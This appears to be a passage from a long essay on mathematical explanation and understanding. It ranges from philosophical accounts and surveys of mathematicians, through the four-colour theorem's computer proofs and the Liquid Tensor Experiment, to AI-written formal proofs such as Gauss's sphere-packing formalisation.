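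Lange's theory leads him into a dispute about mathematical induction, the method of proving a statement for the first whole number and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The theorem that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6 can be proved by induction. The first product, 1 × 2 × 3, is 6, and moving from (n − 1)n(n + 1) to n(n + 1)(n + 2) adds 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because n(n + 1) is even. The theorem can also be proved directly, because any three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number.

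Lange thinks only the direct proof explains the theorem, at least for readers struck by the fact that it holds for every triple. Induction treats the first triple separately. Steiner had also doubted that inductive proofs explain, but his reason was that they usually can't be varied to give new theorems. Lange shows that this one can. For four consecutive numbers, each step adds 4n(n + 1)(n + 2) to the product, which is a multiple of 24 by the theorem about triples.

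That example seems to help the other side. James Robert Brown argued in 1999 that inductive proofs generally do explain, and here induction shows how the result for four numbers follows from the result for three. The first triple also needs very little special treatment, since you could start from 0 × 1 × 2, which is 0, and have almost nothing to check. Lange concedes in a footnote that the inductive proof falls somewhere between an explanation and a proof with no explanatory power. Much of the disagreement is then about how much induction explains, not whether it explains at all.

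### Avigad, Hamami and Morris: what the reader can do

Other philosophers define explanation by its effect on the reader. In *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro and Lehet count a piece of mathematics as explanatory if it produces the right kind of understanding. This account needs a definition of understanding. If understanding is the set of abilities that Avigad describes, the calculator example gives a way to test for it.

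Suppose you ask two people what happens on a calculator that works in base eight, where the digits stand for multiples of 1, 8, 64 and so on. The person who has read only the 16 divisions has no basis for an answer. The person who followed the algebra can replace each 10 with an 8 and collect terms again. The common factor 111 is still there, but in base eight it means 64 + 8 + 1, or 73, so 73 takes the place of 37. This person has understood something the other has not, and we can tell from their answers without asking how either feels about the proof.

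Education researchers have a reason to resist this account. They distinguish between procedural knowledge, such as how to carry out a calculation, and conceptual knowledge, which lets a student use a calculation in an unfamiliar setting. Many see abilities as signs of understanding rather than understanding itself, since a student could memorise the base-eight trick without understanding it. Avigad replies that the relevant abilities include high-level ones, such as seeing an analogy between two fields or recognising a fact about numbers as a case of a general theorem in algebra. Describing these abilities in detail, and how some depend on others, would explain why a student can cope with an unfamiliar setting.

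Avigad admits that the list of abilities is open-ended and depends on context. A student and a number theorist can both understand whole numbers, but the student can do much less with them. He thinks this counts in the theory's favour, because ordinary talk of understanding is vague in the same way. But someone has to choose which abilities to test for, and different choices could lead to different rankings of the same two proofs.

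Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, give a more specific account of what it takes to understand a proof. They compare a written proof to a newspaper report of a bank robbery, which lists what the robbers did but leaves the reader to work out their plan. To understand a proof, on their account, you must reconstruct its plan by seeing how the author broke the main goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones still, until each was a single inference. You must also be able to reproduce the reasoning behind each choice.

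Their illustration is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The proof handles even n first, then odd n, and then combines the two cases. A reader who sees only algebra might accept every line and miss this structure. In the proof about calculator numbers, the important choice is to write the digits as a, a + d and a + 2d. A reader who doesn't see why can check the rest of the algebra and still not understand the proof.

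But the plan of the case-by-case proof is even easier to reconstruct, since it is just to list the 16 numbers and divide each by 37. By Hamami and Morris's test, any schoolchild can understand that proof completely, yet it doesn't explain the theorem. Similarly, a reader can grasp the plan of the even-and-odd proof without noticing that n² + 3n is n(n + 3) and that one of those two factors is always even. Hamami and Morris can reply that their account is of understanding proofs, which they say is usually a precondition for understanding why theorems are true. It would be incomplete as an account of explanation, but it describes very well what line-by-line checking leaves out.

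### Does mathematics explain at all?

Resnik and Kushner doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself. On their view, different audiences want different things from a proof, such as clarity, a certain method or extra information, and call it explanatory when it gives them what they want. Lange answers with the calculator example. You might want to see the 16 divisions, perhaps because you distrust algebra. But seeing them would make you more curious about why they all work, so you would still lack an explanation even though you had the proof you wanted.

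Zelcer (2013), in *Against Mathematical Explanation*, argues that "explanation", as philosophers use the word, doesn't apply to mathematics as it does to science. In science, causes often determine the direction of an explanation. A low barometer reading doesn't explain a storm, but falling air pressure can explain both. Nothing causes a number to be divisible by 37. Lange replies that mathematicians divide a problem into a set-up and a result, which gives explanations a direction. He admits that this division comes from people rather than from the mathematics. This won't satisfy someone who thinks explanation must follow an order in the world independent of us, but the two calculator proofs still differ, whatever we call the difference.

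Philosophers have also disagreed about how often mathematicians talk about explanation. Steiner thought they often did, while Resnik and Kushner thought they rarely did. In 2019, Mejía Ramos and colleagues counted explanatory language in all the papers posted to a large preprint server in the first eight months of 2009. They found that mathematicians described themselves or their work as explaining things about half as often as physicists did. So the idea isn't a philosopher's invention, though mathematicians may not all mean the same thing by it.

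### Experiments on mathematicians' judgements

Most of the theories above rest on a philosopher's intuition that one proof explains and another doesn't. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) object that if a philosopher's intuitions about an example are unusual, a theory that fits them may describe only people who share them. The alternative is to ask many mathematicians for their judgments.

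In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, mostly PhD students and faculty at American universities, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Each person rated how accurately 80 adjectives described the proof, on a five-point scale. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. For example, people who called a proof "striking" also tended to call it "ingenious". They found four main dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

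"Explanatory" didn't belong strongly to any of the four. It was moderately associated with precision and utility, and moderately negatively associated with intricacy, so mathematicians were more likely to call a proof explanatory if it was careful, useful and not too complicated. It had little to do with aesthetics. "Enlightening", though close in meaning, belonged mainly with aesthetics. Its correlation with "beautiful" was 0.57, compared with only 0.20 for "explanatory".

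This counts against Lange's suggestion that explanatory proofs are all beautiful, or at least not ugly, and that their beauty comes from the same source as their explanatory power. One would expect a stronger connection if he were right. The result doesn't refute him, because the mathematicians may not have used "explanatory" in his sense, and some may have meant only that the proof was clearly written. The study also can't show whether mathematicians agree about any particular proof, since each was thinking of a different one.

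The survey of 112 mathematicians that Hanna and Larvor cite, the main study in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, used a single proof. The mathematicians disagreed on all four dimensions, and neither research area nor career stage predicted their disagreement. Inglis and Aberdein inferred that mathematicians would probably disagree about explanatoriness too. They hadn't asked about it, though, since "explanatory" wasn't among the survey's 20 adjectives.

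Mejía Ramos and colleagues, including Inglis, asked mathematicians directly and got a very different result. They showed them two proofs of the same statement and told them to choose the one that better explained why it holds, without thinking about any particular audience. People are usually more consistent when comparing two things than when rating one. Sixteen mathematicians at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University each made 20 comparisons, for a total of 760.

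The statement was that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Moving everything to one side and factoring gives (x − 1)²(x − 4) = 0. The researchers took nine proofs from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof* and used the 760 choices to score each one. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorises the equation, in ordinary prose | 1.52 |
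| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and solves for y | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ for any other x | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Uses a tool from calculus to find the roots | −0.25 |
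| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds the approximate roots by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers split the mathematicians at random into two halves, used each half's choices to score the proofs separately, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. They did this 1,000 times, and the average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores from Auckland and Rutgers also matched closely, as did scores from pure and applied mathematicians.

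That is remarkable agreement, though the choice of proofs probably helped. The visual and experimental arguments may not count as proofs, and any group of people will look consistent if some of the options are much worse than the rest. All nine arguments also concern one piece of school algebra that everyone in the sample understood. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest that agreement might be lower for harder proofs in specialised fields, where readers know different things.

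Some of the scores go against a common opinion among writers on explanation, who have often praised pictures and distrusted proofs by contradiction. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained in 1662 that such proofs force us to agree without showing us why. Here the proof by contradiction came fourth and the picture came second to last. There was only one example of each kind, so these scores show that the common opinion has exceptions, but not that it is wrong in general.

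The gap between the elementary and two-column proofs is more interesting, because the researchers regard them as the same argument. The difference in scores implies that a mathematician would choose the elementary version about 85% of the time. Steiner and Lange judge explanation by the mathematical reasons in a proof, so on their accounts the two should explain equally well. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in the two-column version hindered readers. Psychologists have found that guidance that helps beginners can disrupt experts. If that is the cause, filling in a proof's steps, as a formal proof requires, can make it less explanatory to an expert.

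The study also challenges Lange's claim that some results don't call for an explanation. Nothing about this equation seems striking, yet the mathematicians had no difficulty ranking explanations of it. But they had to choose one proof from each pair, so they may have chosen whichever was easier to read. The low score for the two-column version suggests that some of them did.

### Is explanatoriness stable enough to be a standard?

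Mathematicians' judgment may well be enough to compare how explanatory two proofs of the same theorem are. Mathematicians in two countries ranked nine proofs in nearly the same order without being given a definition of "explanatory". An editor choosing between two proofs could reasonably ask a panel of ten and expect another panel to give a similar answer, at least if everyone on both panels was familiar with the mathematics.

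There is much less reason to trust a verdict on a single proof. Participants in the comparison study didn't have to say whether any of the nine proofs was explanatory, and the "best" of them may explain little. When mathematicians rated one proof in isolation, they disagreed about everything the researchers measured. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, also report an experiment in which mathematicians' judgements of a proof's aesthetic qualities moved towards the judgements of others. That experiment wasn't about explanation, but a famous author's reputation could plausibly have a similar effect on whether readers call a proof explanatory.

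Readers may also mistake a pleasant proof for one they have understood, or the reverse. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, asked undergraduates to judge a proof's aesthetics and assessed their understanding in three ways. The students' ratings of their own understanding correlated moderately with their aesthetic ratings. This doesn't show which judgment influenced the other, but it is a reason not to rely on readers' own reports of either.

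The abilities Avigad describes are a better basis for judging a single proof, whether a person or an AI prover wrote it. An examiner can ask readers why 124421 isn't divisible by 37 and what replaces 37 in base eight, instead of asking whether the algebraic proof explains the calculator numbers. The examiner still has to choose the questions, and for a research paper, writing good ones would take an expert who already understands the paper.

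## The four-colour theorem, proved by computer in 1976

The case-by-case proof about calculator numbers needs 16 divisions, which a patient reader can do in a few minutes. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that also ends in a list of cases, but there were more than a thousand of them, and checking them took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, calls it the first major computer-assisted proof. People have made two easily confused complaints about it: that nobody could check the whole proof, and that it doesn't show why the theorem is true.

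The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a point, and each country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie suggested the theorem in 1852, after he noticed that four colours were enough for the counties of England.

### Why a finite list is enough

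Mathematicians usually replace the map with a graph, a network of dots and lines. Each dot represents a country, and a line joins two dots if their countries are neighbours. They then try to colour the dots so that joined dots have different colours. They can also add lines until these divide the whole picture into triangles, because any colouring that works with the extra lines also works without them.

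Suppose the theorem is false. Then there is a smallest planar graph that can't be coloured with four colours, and every planar graph with fewer vertices can be. The proof shows that this counterexample can't exist.

The simplest step deals with a dot that has three neighbours, such as Luxembourg, which borders Belgium, France and Germany. If the smallest counterexample contained such a dot, you could remove it and colour the rest with four colours, because the rest is smaller. The three neighbours would use at most three colours, so you could put the dot back and give it a colour they don't use. The whole graph would then be coloured, so it would not be a counterexample. The smallest counterexample therefore has no dot with three neighbours. Mathematicians call a small pattern of dots a configuration, and call it reducible if an argument of this kind shows that the smallest counterexample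 can't contain it.

A dot with four neighbours needs a trick that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Suppose the neighbours, in order around the dot, are red, green, blue and yellow, so no colour is free. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of all the dots you can reach from it by stepping only on red and blue dots. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, you can swap red and blue along it, which turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the middle dot. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so you can swap green and yellow on the green neighbour's side and free green instead.

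In a graph made of triangles, the number of lines is three times the number of dots, minus six, so the average number of neighbours per dot is slightly below six. Every such graph therefore contains a dot with three, four or five neighbours. Mathematicians call a list like this an unavoidable set. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the theorem follows.

Kempe thought he had also dealt with a dot with five neighbours. That case can need two colour swaps in a row, and eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that one swap can interfere with the other. Kempe's method still proves that five colours are enough. To prove that four are enough, later mathematicians replaced the dot with five neighbours by larger configurations, but many of the obvious ones don't work. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) notes that colour swaps can't show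 that two adjacent dots with five neighbours each, or three such dots all joined to one another, are reducible.

### What the computer did

Appel and Haken first found an unavoidable set of 1,936 configurations and then cut it to 1,482, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). (Other accounts give slightly different totals.)

Appel and Haken argued on paper that the set was unavoidable, using a method called discharging that Heinrich Heesch had invented. They gave each dot a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, so a dot with five neighbours got +1 and a dot with seven got −1. These charges always add up to 12. They then moved charge between nearby dots according to 487 fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so at least one dot still has a positive charge, and they showed that some configuration from the set must lie near it.

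The computer had to show that each configuration was reducible. For a large configuration, this means showing that every colouring of the ring of dots around it extends inwards, either at once or after some colour swaps. Thomas points out in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that a ring of 14 dots has almost 200,000 colourings to check.

The part on paper was hard to check too. Thomas quotes Appel and Haken's description of it as 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) repeat Appel's recollection of a talk that Haken's son gave at Berkeley in 1977. Listeners over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

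### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko gave the best-known version of the complaint about checking. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. Nobody could go through the reducibility calculations in a lifetime. We believe them because we trust the machine from experience, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first piece of mathematics that people knew partly by experiment, and that mathematicians would have to change what they meant by "proof".

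Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's complicated argument is not a different kind of argument because some readers can't follow it, and in Teller's view neither is a computer's argument that no mathematician can follow. Anyone who worries about a mistake is worrying about whether the proof is correct, and people did that long before computers.

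Also in 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new. They argued that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine does the calculating. Mathematicians who believed Lucas's result about 2⁶⁷ − 1, for example, had already relied on calculation.

Teller seems right about what a proof is, but he doesn't explain how anyone knows that this one is correct. Detlefsen and Luker's reply is stronger, because it leaves only a difference of scale between Appel and Haken's calculation and Lucas's. Empirical knowledge also doesn't have to be doubtful. The logician Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that we know the theorem partly from experience, but thinks a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

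Tymoczko also used "surveyable" sometimes to mean that a person can check every step of a proof, and sometimes to mean that a person can take in the proof at a glance. Secco and Pereira suggest a clearer distinction, due to O. Bradley Bassler, between checking the steps (local surveyability) and grasping why those steps are enough to prove the theorem (global surveyability). By that definition the four-colour proof is globally surveyable, at least in outline. A reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem without knowing why so many configurations all turn out to be reducible.

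### How much doubt there was

Thurston attributed the controversy to a wish for understanding and said that it had "little to do with doubt" about the theorem or the proof. He was probably right that many mathematicians wanted understanding, but he understated the doubt. Ellen Gethner, a mathematician quoted by Quanta Magazine, describes a fear that a power surge might make the computer miss the one configuration that would have invalidated the proof.

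The part of the proof done on paper worried people for longer than the computer part. Ulrich Schmidt spent a year checking it for a master's thesis, got through about 40 per cent of one of its two parts, and found an error, which Appel and Haken repaired. Thomas and three colleagues tried to verify the proof and soon gave up. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) says that apparently nobody had ever independently checked the whole discharging argument.

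What happened next separates the two complaints fairly well, because mathematicians removed most of the doubt without finding a much better explanation.

Thomas and his colleagues gave up on the old proof and wrote their own. Their proof, in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997), used 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules, and the computer now checked unavoidability as well. Thomas's student Christopher Carl Heckman rewrote the unavoidability check in another programming language and got the same result, and another student, Tom Fowler, verified the reducibility part. The computer checks took several hours on ordinary equipment. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians accepted this proof immediately.

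In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a more intelligible and convincing proof needed more computing, and that the goal should be a single run of a program that somebody had proved correct.

Georges Gonthier more or less achieved this in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. He explains in *Formal Proof* that running the same program again is weak evidence, because it can't reveal the programmer's own mistakes. In 2000 he proved that part of the 1997 code was correct, but he then had to ask whether his specification for the code was right. He decided that the only solution was to formalise the whole theorem. Readers could then see what he had proved by looking at the theorem's formal statement, and could ignore the specifications of the programs inside the proof.

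A single large configuration involves about 20 million cases, too many to write out, so Gonthier wrote a procedure that tests whether a configuration is reducible and proved, once, that its positive answers are always right. Coq then ran the procedure on each configuration. Hales later also went from a computer proof of the Kepler conjecture to a formal one. Tymoczko could still say that we trust Coq because of experience, but that experience comes from many people using it on many other proofs.

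### What people still found missing

The complaints continued after 2005, when they should have ended if people had cared only about certainty. In September 2026 Cook wrote that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but that there has never been a proof that a person could read and then see why four colours are enough. Carsten Thomassen, a graph theorist, told Quanta Magazine that he wanted a proof without a computer and would "never stop thinking about that". Distrust of computers can't be his main reason, since he had just helped to produce a new computer proof. Thomas described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in an article outlining his own proof of it.

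This supports Thurston's view that certainty doesn't satisfy the wish for understanding. It is weaker evidence about the reaction in 1976, because people who wanted only a reliable check would have stopped complaining once they got one. Those who still complain are mostly people who love the problem. Some of what they miss may be brevity or elegance rather than an explanation.

Edward Swart, another of Tymoczko's critics, argued that if the four-colour proof doesn't explain its theorem, then no proof by exhaustion (checking every case) explains anything, even when the cases are few enough to check in your head. Lange would probably accept that, since he says the same about the 16 divisions by 37. The four-colour proof explains more than those divisions, because it shows why a finite check can settle a question about infinitely many maps. But it gives no common reason why the check succeeds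 for every configuration on the list. The list is unlikely to be the reason, because several very different lists work equally well.

### A new proof in 2026

The lists of configurations have recently grown longer. Steinberger used 2,822, all of a simpler type called D-reducible, for which colour swaps alone are enough. In March 2026, Inoue, Kawarabayashi, Thomassen and three colleagues posted a proof with 8,202, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. They wanted a faster way to colour maps, which required a stronger theorem.

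The older proofs guarantee only one place where you can simplify a graph, either a reducible configuration or a short loop of lines. You simplify there, colour what is left and restore what you removed, so you repeat a slow step for almost every dot. Inoue and colleagues proved that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and that they are far enough apart to simplify together. They found them by also searching the "flat" regions left out of earlier proofs, where the charge is zero after discharging.

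Their first algorithm takes about n log n steps for a graph with n dots, compared with n² for the 1997 method. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*, a follow-up from October, reduced this to a multiple of n. Thomassen explains in Nield (2026), *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution*, that a map with ten times as many countries now takes about ten times as long to colour, compared with about a hundred times as long using the 1997 method.

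In some ways the new proof is harder for people to check than Gonthier's. The programs must cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which they sort into groups, and the checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. There is no formal proof. Inoue and colleagues say the computation is so large that a formal proof would need a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of the programming language C++. They also say that no human needs to look at the configurations.

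Yet they also say that their proof "aims to explain why" planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing lines) have so many places to simplify, and that people should read and understand everything except the program runs. Their case is reasonable, because before 2026 a reader could have thought that a large map might contain only one such place, and now we know that there are many. That makes the four-colour theorem look less like a matter of luck, though it still isn't the simple explanation that Thomassen wants.

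### The ideas that spread

Some mathematicians understand the four-colour proofs well enough to build on them. Thomas reports that discharging has become a standard tool in graph theory, and that Fowler extended the reducibility check to a more general result. The flat regions in the 2026 proof also occur in large graphs on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, and its authors are now using their methods to study colouring there. Gonthier began his formal proof mainly to test the software, but he had to replace pictures of maps with exact rules for moving around them, and in doing so found what he believes is a new definition of planarity.

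If understanding is judged by the abilities that Avigad describes, specialists understand these proofs rather well, partly because people designed the arguments and computers mostly checked cases. A person can learn the ideas that spread most widely, colour swaps and discharging, without a computer. The lists of configurations have had some further use, since the 2026 list includes all of Steinberger's.

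Unlike Appel and Haken's proof, Kempe's 1879 argument for the four-colour theorem failed, but it was so easy to follow and adapt that every correct proof since has used his colour swaps.

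## The Liquid Tensor Experiment: understanding gained from formal checking

Formal proof made the four-colour theorem more certain without explaining it much better. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a later project in Lean, both confirmed and helped explain a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, in the foundations of topology. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at the University of Bonn, asked volunteers to check the theorem, which he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wasn't sure the proof was correct. It was correct apart from some small slips. While the volunteers were checking it, Scholze came to understand why the proof worked, which he hadn't known when he wrote it.

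### What the theorem is for

Many mathematical objects combine algebra with a notion of nearness. You can add real numbers, for example, and say when one is close to another. Mathematicians normally describe nearness with topological spaces, which don't fit well with algebra. Suppose you take two copies of the real numbers, one as usual and one in which no two numbers count as close. Sending each number to itself matches the copies exactly and preserves addition. In a well-behaved algebraic theory, that would make them the same object, but here they are different.

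Clausen and Scholze avoid the problem with condensed sets, which treat a space as a set of disconnected points, some of them glued together. For example, the strings of digits after "0." are disconnected from one another, and you get the continuous line from 0 to 1 only by declaring that pairs such as 0.0999… and 0.1000… are the same number.

If condensed sets are to replace topological spaces, they must also work in functional analysis, which studies spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The theorem is the main step in showing that they do. It states that certain groups, known as Ext groups, are all zero. Roughly, the first Ext group of two objects records the ways to combine them into a larger one, other than by putting them side by side. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, report that the theorem has already led to new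 algebraic proofs of results that used to need analysis. (Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the Lean project.)

### Why Scholze was unsure

Scholze built the proof almost entirely in his head during one week in July 2019, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021). He worked through a hangover to finish it that Friday because he doubted he could rebuild the argument after the weekend. He didn't write it down until November. The proof depends on many constants that he had to choose in exactly the right order, and he found it hard to tell how much changing one would affect the others.

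Commelin's slides, *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023), go through the ten reasons Scholze gave for wanting a formal proof. Study groups around the world had worked on condensed mathematics, but all the ones Scholze knew of had stopped short of this proof, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. He expected people to use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had once satisfied some top mathematicians with a proof of a well-known conjecture that turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

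### The order of the work

Scholze identified one technical result, Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes, as the part he worried about. Commelin made it the first target and needed a month just to write its formal statement. He then opened the project to others.

The volunteers worked from a blueprint, a detailed, human-readable version of the proof with links to the Lean code. Commelin and Patrick Massot produced it by editing and expanding Scholze's notes (Scholze, Commelin and Massot 2023, *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*). A graph showed which lemmas depended on which others and how much remained to do. Commelin posted separate pieces on an online discussion board, and people took the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student, spent a week on Gordan's lemma, a known result close to his own field. Scholze answered questions on the same board throughout.

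Lean accepted Theorem 9.4 on 29 May 2021. The volunteers had found some imprecisions, all of which they could fix. One imprecision, about how to measure sizes after a space has been collapsed, had Scholze "sweating a little bit" for a day.

Getting from Theorem 9.4 to the main theorem took another year, mostly because Lean's library lacked the necessary algebra. The team had to define Ext groups before they could state the theorem properly. They finished on 14 July 2022. In the discussion of the announcement that Commelin (2022) drafted, a contributor counted 90,967 lines of code and 3,400 lemmas.

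### What changed on the way

To compute Ext groups, mathematicians usually replace a complicated object with a chain of simpler ones, called a resolution. Scholze had used Breen–Deligne resolutions, which nobody can write down explicitly. The proof that they exist relies on stable homotopy theory, an advanced subject that Lean's library didn't cover. So Commelin listed the properties of the resolutions that the proof of Theorem 9.4 used, and found an easier object with the same properties.

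The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, an update written between the two milestones, explains how this simplified the rest of the proof. The construction must treat all groups uniformly, and applying it to two copies of a group must give essentially the same thing as two copies of the result. An older construction by Saunders Mac Lane has both properties. It isn't a resolution, but the team found a lemma, new as far as they knew, that makes it good enough: if all the Ext groups are zero for Mac Lane's version of an object, they are zero for the object itself. The proof of Scholze's theorem therefore no longer needed stable homotopy theory.

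Scholze's own discovery was about convexity. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Functional analysis relies heavily on convexity, but the theorem concerns spaces where the size of a point (x, y) is |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ, and p can be less than 1. If p is ½, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), has size about 1.41. So the points of size at most 1 don't form a convex region.

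Scholze's proof moves from real numbers to series with whole-number coefficients, much like binary expansions. A term a/2ⁿ would normally have size |a|ᵖ times a weight that depends on n. With whole-number coefficients, the proof can use |a| instead of |a|ᵖ, which gives the same answer when a is 0 or 1 and behaves well halfway between two points. When Scholze posted the challenge, he didn't understand why the proof had to leave the real numbers. He now says the key step turns a non-convex problem over the reals into a convex problem over the integers.

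Scholze noticed this because the volunteers had to formalise so much convex geometry to prove Gordan's lemma in Lean. The lemma states that every whole-number point in a suitable cone is a sum of points from a finite list of such points, with repeats allowed. For example, every whole-number point with y between 0 and 2x is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2).

He might have noticed anyway, since he had good reason to keep thinking about the proof. But the claim that people understood it better doesn't depend only on his memory. The team could replace one of the proof's main tools, and it answered a question that Scholze had left open in his notes. Avigad proposes judging understanding by abilities of this kind. In another talk, *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin (2022) says that his attempts to understand the proof on paper had "all failed dramatically". By mid-2021, when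 Scholze asked himself who understood it besides its authors, he named the computer and only one of the project's about fifteen contributors, Commelin.

### Abstraction boundaries

Scholze said that his main difficulty in finding the proof was that he couldn't keep all the objects in his "RAM". Commelin and Topaz explain that Lean helped with this through abstraction boundaries, which separate what an object does from how it is built. The specification lists what the object must do, and the rest of the proof may rely only on that list.

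The team used Ext groups this way before anyone had defined them in Lean. A contributor can write "sorry" in place of a definition or proof, and Lean accepts it as a placeholder to be filled in later. The team could name the Ext groups, write "sorry" for the definition, and list the properties they needed, with a "sorry" for each proof. Everyone else could use those properties immediately. Later the team had to extend the definition to cover chains of objects as well as single ones. Proofs that used only the listed properties could stay as they were, and Lean flagged any proofs that broke.

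Papers have lemmas too, but later arguments can depend on more than what a lemma states. An author may write "by the proof of Lemma 4" because the lemma as stated is too weak, or rely on an assumption made at the start of a section, which the reader has forgotten. Commelin and Topaz call this accidental complexity, as opposed to the inherent complexity of the ideas. Lean prevents much of it. Once Lean has checked a proof, the rest of the project can use only the fact that the statement holds. Anyone who wants to reuse a construction from inside the proof has to take it out and name it. This let Commelin concentrate on one lemma, finish it, and return to the overall argument.

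A specification can also help outsiders trust the result. The main theorem depends on more than 1,000 definitions, too many to read, and it would be trivially true if one of them made every Ext group zero. The team therefore wrote five short files of examples that show the main objects behaving as mathematicians expect. One proves that a particular Ext group isn't zero.

This account explains the simpler construction very well, because Commelin found it by writing a specification, which hid details he didn't need. It doesn't explain Scholze's discovery about convexity. Gordan's lemma is well known, so a paper can cite it without proving it, which is what an abstraction boundary allows. Scholze learned something because the volunteers had to prove the lemma in full, which exposed a detail that papers skip.

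Boundaries also let people contribute without understanding the whole, which Commelin counts as an advantage. This helps a project that needs many volunteers, but it also makes a finished formal proof poor evidence that its contributors understand the theorem.

### When an AI system writes the formal proof

Other formal proofs have led to new mathematics. Avigad's *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) reports that methods from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture helped Hales prove further conjectures in geometry. But people wrote these proofs and had to think about every step. *Thinking Machines* (2025) warns that automatic formalisation may bypass this kind of reflection entirely.

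The closest comparison is the sphere-packing project described in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement of equal spheres in eight dimensions is denser than the E8 packing, which was already known. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started to formalise her proof, again with a blueprint and volunteers. The project had about 20,000 lines of code when Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the formalisation in five days and brought the total to 80,000.

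Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad (2026) calls the formalisation on its own "close to worthless" in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. The volunteers had wanted to understand her results better and build a library for later work. Before Gauss took over, they had been learning in much the same way as Commelin. For instance, Lean's library lacked some standard tools for integration, so they had to find an unusual proof of a formula about modular forms, the functions at the centre of Viazovska's argument.

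Gauss relied on the definitions and the plan that people had written, but it divided up its own work less usefully. It introduced many small definitions with few supporting lemmas, and often repeated an argument instead of turning it into a lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others proved facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. The team is still investigating how closely the code follows the intended proof. This matters because Scholze's confidence grew as he watched people translate his manuscript line by line and catch small slips.

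People can still learn from Gauss's code. It contains an argument about deforming paths that the team hadn't yet formalised and now wants to generalise. Gauss also proved a general result that was suggested in the blueprint but not needed for the theorem.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem involved even less human thought. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics for it, and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. The AI agents needed abstraction boundaries too. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the software, reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project and duplicated work. They succeeded after they began using a shared graph of theorem statements, each described in ordinary language. Those descriptions could help a human reader navigate the proof's 13 million lines. But Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise a more modern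 proof, said that Anthropic's version "adds nothing" to the mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. His own project still has to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof.

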